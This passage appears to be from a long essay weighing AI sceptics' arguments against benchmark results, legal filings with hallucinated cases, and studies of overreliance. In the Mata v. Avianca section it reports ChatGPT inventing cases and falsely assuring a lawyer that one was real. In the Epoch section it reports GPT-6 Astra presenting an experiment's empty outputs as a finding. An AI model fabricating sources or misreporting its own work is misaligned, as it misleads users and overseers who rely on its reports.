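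In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) recommends that students study Bender and Koller's paper together with the natural counter-arguments. A common one is that the people who wrote about bears knew something about them, so the patterns in their text carry information about bears. A system that predicts the text well enough may have to learn some of that information.

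### Grape juice

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. That August, the psychologist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus tested it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had reviewed Domingos's book. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

Marcus and Davis published six of the results from tests of GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one prompt, somebody pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a host needs to get a wide dining table through a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how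 words go together but nothing about the world, and that more data would make such systems more fluent without making them trustworthy.

The grape juice question is the most famous of the six and probably the least fair. A drink that "looks okay", a sniff and a blocked nose sound like the start of a murder mystery. GPT-3 was trained to produce likely continuations, not sound advice, and a death is a fairly likely one here. Marcus and Davis gave much the same explanation, that the phrase about dying often follows sentences like those, but they took it as proof that GPT-3 hadn't thought about juice. The failure on the table saw question is harder to excuse.

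They also expected defenders to reword the questions, and did it themselves. Told that its job was to say which mixtures were dangerous, and given a choice of two answers, GPT-3 picked "safe". Marcus and Davis replied that a user has no way of knowing in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to trust GPT-3. (The reworded question is weak evidence for the defenders in any case, because a coin would have picked "safe" half the time.)

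The magazine article showed six failures but not the overall score, so its readers could not tell how often GPT-3 succeeded. But Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, put all 157 tests online. They had run most of the prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always giving its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. GPT-3 therefore succeeded 45% of the time on questions that two experienced critics had chosen to probe its weaknesses.

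Davis acknowledged the same problem in a later batch of results, which he described in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He said he had left out about ten right answers to variations on one story.

Marcus had earlier published a set of questions that GPT-2 failed. A LessWrong user gave them to GPT-3, which handled them all well, according to *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* One question was how many cookies there are on two plates that hold one each. The user had framed the questions as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers "clearly and correctly". This framing signals to a text predictor that it is continuing a clever person's text, without giving away any answers.

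### What one failure proves

Let *p*(*w*) be the chance that a model answers a question correctly when the user words it as *w*, and let *q*(*w*) be the share of users who would choose that wording. Then

$$\text{reliability} = \sum_w q(w)\,p(w), \qquad \text{capability} = \max_w\, p(w),$$

leaving out any wording that gives the answer away. A published failure shows that *p*(*w*) is below 1 for one wording. If few people would use that wording, it hardly affects reliability. It puts no limit on capability, since the model may do much better with a different wording.

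One failure doesn't show much even about its own wording if the model's answers vary from run to run. After *n* failures in *n* independent tries, the success rates that remain plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, are those up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model has failed a question on every try, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 95% after one try and about 26% after ten. A screenshot of one wrong answer could therefore come from a model that gets the question right nine times out of ten.

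And *p*(*w*) describes only one model, so a sceptic who predicts that the next model will fail too needs a theory of why this one failed. Bender and Koller had such a theory, and so did the most prominent sceptics who came after them.

### A pushed table, a wall and a stubborn man

LeCun gave his example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because everybody already knows it, so a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

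Text-only models were answering the question correctly by 2023. LeCun may have been right that no text stated the fact explicitly, but novels often describe people bumping into tables and spilling drinks. His claim was wrong as he worded it, but his broader view that machines need more than text to act well in the physical world has held up better, as the slow progress of robot hands suggests.

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. One of his examples was an image system that labelled an apple as an iPod because a paper sign on it read "iPod". He argued that bigger models were scoring better without getting much better at comprehension or truthfulness, and that further progress would require combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Within about a month, OpenAI presented the image generator DALL-E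 2 and Google presented the language model PaLM, and GPT-4 followed a year later.

Progress with neural networks did not stall, so Marcus was wrong if that is what he meant by the wall. He has a better case if he meant that size alone would not make models reliable, because companies went on to add training from human feedback, long chains of reasoning and outside tools. Some of those tools are the kind he wanted. For example, the programs that check AI-written mathematical proofs work entirely by explicit rules.

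In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in The New York Times, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, that systems like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain. They thought such a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, rather than that there is no point in talking to him. Current models interpret the sentence correctly and can explain its grammar.

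Chomsky and his colleagues also argued that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones, and so reveal nothing about how people learn to speak. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about ease of learning by training versions of GPT-2 on scrambled and otherwise unnatural forms of English. The models had more difficulty learning these than ordinary English.

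The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he wants sceptics to stop arguing this way. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) lists both Chomsky's essay and talk of AI hitting a wall among the things a responsible sceptic avoids. His own doubts are about how fast and how much AI will change the world, and they would remain however many questions the models answered correctly.

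### The same blunders, opposite advice

LeCun cited the models' stupidity to calm fears about AI. In May 2024, after a departing head of safety research at OpenAI warned that controlling much smarter machines was urgent, LeCun wrote that people first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". That October he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He said that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, all of which language models lacked.

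Those gaps matter for loss of control but much less for misuse, because a model that has them can still write a convincing email impersonating somebody's bank.

Marcus drew the opposite conclusion, that unreliable AI needs regulation. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that companies had built machines "like bulls in a china shop". He cited a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. He asked for a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new drugs, and for an agency that could monitor products afterwards and recall them. His evidence supports this, since an unreliable system that millions of people consult will hurt some of them. But a case for regulation that depends on unreliability gets weaker as models improve, even if they are becoming more dangerous in other ways.

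Bender also wanted regulation, but she objected to the talk of catastrophe that often came with it. In March 2023 an open letter, which Marcus signed, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the companies and people who deployed it, not from imaginary digital minds. The four had called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper, whose examples included a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

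LeCun, Marcus and Bender agreed that the models did not understand what they wrote, but LeCun was asking whether such machines could take over, while Marcus and Bender were asking what happens when people rely on them. Bender also claimed that extinction is a distraction. That claim needs separate support, because a mistranslated greeting shows that AI is already hurting people but does not show what better systems will be able to do.

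### Tests that people set in advance

A test of language models is fairer if people choose it before seeing the models' answers. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asked what was too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so a program was supposed to need common sense to get both right. The best score in the only contest, held in 2016, was 58%, while guessing gets about 50%. Within a few years language models were scoring around 90%.

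Davis and Marcus helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which accepts that programs had beaten the test but does not accept that they had acquired common sense. It cites work in which scores dropped significantly after researchers corrected flaws in the questions and the scoring. This defence of their view of AI is reasonable, but it is no more reassuring than Brooks's point about chess programs, because the programs passed a test that experts had designed to require common sense.

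The blogger Scott Alexander thought that most blunders would disappear with the next few models. To support this view, in June 2022 he tried six prompts from *GPT-3, Bloviator* on a newer version of GPT-3. OpenAI had by then also trained the model to follow instructions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of size. He then bet a reader $100 that, by June 2025, an image generator would get at least three of five scenes exactly right, with ten tries at each. The scenes included an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and image generators at the time tended to mix up who was holding or wearing what.

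He declared victory too early, after three months. The Google generator he used wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and readers disputed some of the pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms in 2025, before the deadline. The bet required only one good picture in ten, so it tested whether a generator could draw a scene at all, even if it usually failed.

Professional forecasters did worse than Alexander on mathematics. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. The tournament's AI specialists gave 8.6%, which was also low but almost four times higher. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so this is only one piece of evidence. Williams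 thinks the overall record favours the people who expected rapid progress, though anyone can pick forecasts selectively, just as Davis's readers might have feared he did with prompts. Musk's robotaxi forecasts, for example, would count against that view.

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new instead of how much it has memorised. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games with no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation has replaced the test each time models began to master it.

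| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | An early version of o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Leading models: under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first test lasted about five years, the second about eighteen months and the third six months. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

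The scores depend a good deal on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup. If the setup can change a score by 30 points, even a careful test gives only a minimum for what a model can do.

### What still fails

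In 2026, researchers were still finding simple questions that good models missed. *BrainBench* (2026) reports a test of eight models from the Claude and GPT families, with ten runs of every question. The Claude models got 74% to 80% right and the GPT-5.4 models 70% to 74%, against about 40% for the older GPT-4o. Across all eight, accuracy averaged only 40% on the hardest kinds of question, such as those with an unstated physical constraint. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner, where the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there to be washed.

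Some of language models' mistakes have become more like people's. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) reports that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models increasingly gave the answers that ordinary human reasoning would predict, including the wrong ones. The share of human-like fallacies rose from 18% to 34%. People are likely to miss a mistake they would have made themselves, though they can easily spot an absurd one, such as suggesting a bathing suit for court.

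Long pieces of work are a more useful test than trick questions, because most of the dangers that worry people would take many steps. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, the best AI agent produced acceptable work 2.5% of the time in October 2025 (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By July 2026 the best score was 16.1% (Import AI, 2026). In another test, models work from weeks' worth of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks (The Decoder, *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*).

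That 3% makes the model look worse than it is. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each of them 85% of the time, it will meet them all on

$$0.85^{20} \approx 4\%$$

of tasks. A customer who wants finished work will be disappointed nearly every time. One who is happy to fix three things out of 20 may save a lot of effort.

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this counts as failing,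 because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. They had already removed one task, drawing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try and Epoch had begun to hand that work over.

Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That same month, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann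 hypothesis.

Those faults are evidence against loss of control, because a machine that sticks with its first attempt and can't tell good work from bad is unlikely to fix its own errors. Epoch AI also had models play a complex board game repeatedly, and in July it saw little evidence that they learned from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026), an ability that LeCun could fairly point out cats have.

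The same faults make accidents more likely when the user can't judge the result. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Hong and colleagues caught the mistake because they knew what such an experiment should look like.

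## Court filings with invented cases

In early 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about thirty years' experience, asked ChatGPT about an area of law he didn't know. He was therefore less able than Epoch's researchers to spot a model's mistakes.

His client, Roberto Mata, said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers injuries on international flights. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and needed earlier decisions to support this.

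### Mata v. Avianca

Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened next in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). The firm worked mainly in state courts, and its research subscription gave it limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy extends the time limit, and it made the argument without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Researchers call this a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A request for supporting cases implies that they exist, so the most likely continuation is text that looks like a case.

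Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March after checking little more than its style. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the cases, he and Schwartz submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a suit over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about being denied boarding, and another cites itself as a precedent.

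Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. This answer could not verify the case, because ChatGPT had also supplied the case. Schwartz gave two different accounts of when he had asked. In May he implied that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him before he gave the court the cases. In June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicions.

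Overreliance can explain the filing of 1 March, but not all of the lawyers' later conduct. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April. On 22 June 2023 he ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

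### The count since 2023

Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, and called that hope naive. He was writing about a database of the same name that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had started in April 2025. It lists rulings from around the world in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

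The database had 149 cases in early June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. Robert (2026) reported the latest total, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries on 12 October and found lawyers in 587 of 1,492, or 39%. Rulings involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

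### Why publicity and better models did not stop it

Several things have to happen before a case enters the database. Somebody drafts a filing with AI, the AI invents something, the person filing misses it, and a court notices and writes about it. The number of rulings is therefore roughly

$$R = F \cdot e \cdot u \cdot d$$

where *F* is the number of filings that people draft with AI, *e* the share containing invented material, *u* the share of those that go to court uncorrected, and *d* the share of uncorrected ones that a court catches and rules on. Better models lower *e*. But if *F* grows tenfold, *e* falls by two-thirds and *d* doubles, *R* still rises almost sevenfold.

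There is good evidence that *F* grew. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in almost no complaints from 2022 but in more than a third of those it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimate against filings known to contain hallucinations and filings from before ChatGPT. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

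Some of the rise probably came from better detection, as opponents and judges learned to look for invented cases. American rulings involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, and it is hard to believe that lawyers' use of AI grew that much in a year. eDiscovery Today doubted this explanation, asking why nobody had then found many older cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database lists rulings, and a judge who missed an invented case in 2023 left no ruling about it to find.

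Neither explanation accounts for why lawyers who had heard of the danger still didn't look up their cases, which usually takes minutes. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who headed his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy on AI and had put over 200 staff through training. After learning that quotations in his brief did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the wrong account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

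Others thought their software had already checked the citations. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that one of State Farm's outside lawyers believed her AI tool was connected to Westlaw and checked citations itself. It wasn't, and invented cases ended up in eight filings. Her mistake resembles the Tempe safety driver's automation complacency, but a lawyer has hours or days to check. Publicity in the legal press was never likely to help people representing themselves much, and many of them can't afford a lawyer to check their citations.

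The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The fourth quarter was little more than half over, and Charlotin may still find more rulings from it, but the decline began well before then. He largely credits better models and tools. The rise and fall match the earlier example of uncaught errors.

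The database can't show whether other errors have replaced invented cases. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Noticing a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the lawsuit, whereas anyone can discover an invented case by searching for it.

### How often the tools are wrong

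Companies that sell legal research tools tried to solve the problem by having software search a collection of real documents and pass the results to the language model. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions to the leading products in 2024. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still cited the finding about the tools in 2026.

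These rates don't mean that a third of the citations were invented. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a real source for something the source didn't support. But even the lower rate is high for daily use. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions at a 17% error rate will get at least one bad answer with probability

$$1 - 0.83^{10} \approx 0.84.$$

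The products have changed since 2024, so the rates can't be used to judge the tools of 2026. They do show that a tool's connection to a legal database was a poor reason to stop checking its output.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures something narrower with its AA-Omniscience test. It asks factual questions and allows the model to say that it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

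$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions the model did not answer correctly}},$$

so it measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

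It is easy to misread 59% as the share of answers that are false. Three invented models, each with 100 questions, show the difference:

| Correct | Wrong | Declined or incomplete | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 95 | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The model in the bottom row gives the fewest false answers of the three, but its rate is six times that of the model in the top row.

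The spread among leading models suggests that guessing depends at least partly on how developers train them. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI gave a reason for it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, so a model trained to do well on them should always guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains from answering only if

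$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With *k* = 3, it should decline unless it is at least 75% sure. A lawyer who might face sanctions over one invented case would want a much higher *k*.

### What users think the models know

A model's guesses would do less harm if people could recognise them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can. They gave 301 participants 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, and called the difference the calibration gap.

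People consistently overestimated how reliable the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, such as by expressing doubt when it was low, the gap between perceived and actual reliability narrowed. This suggests the models had some usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their usual wording didn't convey it. However, the participants were answering quiz questions with nothing at stake and couldn't look anything up.

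In an older trial, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to do tasks typical of their work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training. On one set of tasks that was within GPT-4's abilities, such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

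The researchers had designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84.5% of those without AI got it right, and the share among those with AI was 19 percentage points lower on average. If anything, the training made things worse. AI users' written advice also got higher marks for quality, even when the recommendation was wrong, which makes the error harder for the next reader to catch.

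Current models could probably do that brand task. The trial is still relevant because the consultants, who were well educated and knew the business, couldn't tell which task was beyond the model's abilities.

Relying on a machine may also leave people worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

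The study wasn't randomised, and lost skill may not explain the whole fall. In the later period, even examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than the doctors had found unaided before. Randomised trials have generally shown that such AI raises detection, so something else may also have changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

Better evidence of cause and effect comes from schools. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher during practice, but 17% lower than the control group in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam. (Those students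 were failing to acquire a skill, which is different from an experienced doctor losing one.)

Relying on AI can be reasonable, since people make many errors without it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided against people who never responded. Major defects should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases, and the award should have been smaller in another 10%. In a test of reviewers, AI assistance that cited the relevant documents cut errors by up to 62% on the requirements that needed the most searching. The citations let reviewers check the AI's answers against the documents, which Schwartz's excerpts did not allow.

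### Harm from systems that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst, makes the general case that AI products often hurt people because they don't work. It argues that companies, regulators and even critics tend to assume that a product does what its maker says, and then debate whether using it is ethical. Its examples include Michigan's MiDAS system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of those people, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and it took two years to clear him.

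Raji and colleagues sort the failures by cause. Some products attempt the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others have engineering faults, break down after release in conditions nobody tested, or never had the abilities the seller advertised. They want regulators to use tools such as consumer protection and product liability law to make sellers prove that their products work.

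Domingos had said much the same about stupid machines in 2015. Raji and colleagues support the claim with a collection of reported incidents, which shows that such harm is real and varied. But reported incidents aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of AI's total harm comes from broken products.

People who worry mainly about catastrophe can accept all this and still reply that such harms are limited and correctable, because an invented case damages only one lawsuit, somebody notices, and the court corrects the error. Charlotin himself says there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", and American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, Avianca's lawyers spotted the problem in two weeks, and no false precedent entered the law.

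Other cases fit the argument badly. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. A New York federal judge ended a lawsuit as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony used in the appeal. New Mexico's high court caught it, but the lawyer's client had the most to lose.

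Courts are also unusually good at catching this kind of error, because the other side has a reason to check, past decisions are on record, and a judge reads the filing. Even so, nobody knows how many errors get through. The database's 2,334 cases would imply about 4,700 in all if courts caught half of the filings with invented material, and about 47,000 if they caught one in twenty. Stanford HAI notes that fake citations have turned up in the work of prosecutors and even judges, and a judge's ruling takes effect unless somebody appeals.

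MiDAS is a harder case for the reply because one faulty system repeated its mistake thousands of times against people who had little means of contesting it. Each error could in principle be corrected, but not in time to keep Russell out of bankruptcy. Correction also needs people who can still do the job themselves, and the results from Poland and Turkey suggest that this can't be taken for granted. The reply is sound as a comparison with human extinction, which nobody could correct afterwards. But it is a reason to be relaxed about unreliable AI only where someone has the skill, time and motive to check the AI's work.

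### Where experts rank overreliance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published by MIT, reports a survey in which 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. Between the survey's three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 8th when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th for expected severity.

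The two rankings came from different groups, because all the experts chose their top concerns but only those with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to outsiders, or that the severity scale misses part of what worries people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also defines the category to include emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI, as well as cases like a lawyer trusting a chatbot.

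The experts thought even the harm they ranked twentieth could be catastrophic. On average they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy. These figures average personal judgements, and small changes in the definitions could change them, so they are weak evidence about how likely any particular disaster is.

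The experts rated false or misleading information, which covers errors that AI systems generate inadvertently, among the five most severe risks. It scored 3.44 on a five-point scale, and the highest-rated risk scored 3.49. The cases ChatGPT invented for Schwartz fall into this category, while his belief in them falls under a risk the experts rated among the least severe.

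## The summer of 2025 and the case against regulation

Many people had decided that AI progress was stalling by the time those experts rated the risks in late 2025. Between June and August they had seen a study of puzzles, a trial with programmers, a report on company projects and a disappointing launch by OpenAI. White House officials then declared that the alarming forecasts had been wrong.

### Apple's puzzles

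Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested how far the working helps, using puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes

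$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In another puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, but past a certain puzzle size both kinds got almost nothing right. As reasoning models neared that size, they also began to write out less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Giving them a correct method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be reaching fundamental barriers.

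Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests. Models can write only a limited number of tokens, which are short chunks of text. At about 10 tokens a move, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to do the impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed this. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. (He credited an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing of his reply.)

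Both objections are correct, but they don't explain most of the failures. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the full answer needs at most about 2,500 tokens. On eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs. Most of the river puzzle failures remained, because the models had usually failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

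Small errors also add up over a long list of moves, but that doesn't seem to be enough either. Suppose a model solves the five-disk puzzle 98% of the time and slips at a steady rate per move. It should then solve the eight-disk puzzle

$$0.98^{255/31} \approx 85\%$$

of the time. DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models that Apple's researchers tested, managed 18%. So the models of early 2025 really were bad at carrying out long procedures by hand.

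Apple's researchers didn't let the models use tools. That is reasonable for studying how a model reasons, but an attacker or a runaway agent could write a program, so the result is weak evidence about what such models could do in the world. It does count somewhat against the risk of loss of control, since a model that loses its place after forty moves is likely to lose its place in a long plan too.

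### Slower, and convinced they were faster

In July METR published a trial that tested whether AI was useful to people who were already good at their jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers. They supplied 246 tasks from large software projects on which they had worked for five years on average. For each task, the researchers in effect tossed a coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI. They then calculated

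$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

after adjusting for how hard each task looked beforehand. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact *S* was +19%. A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, and the programmer came away thinking it had taken 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

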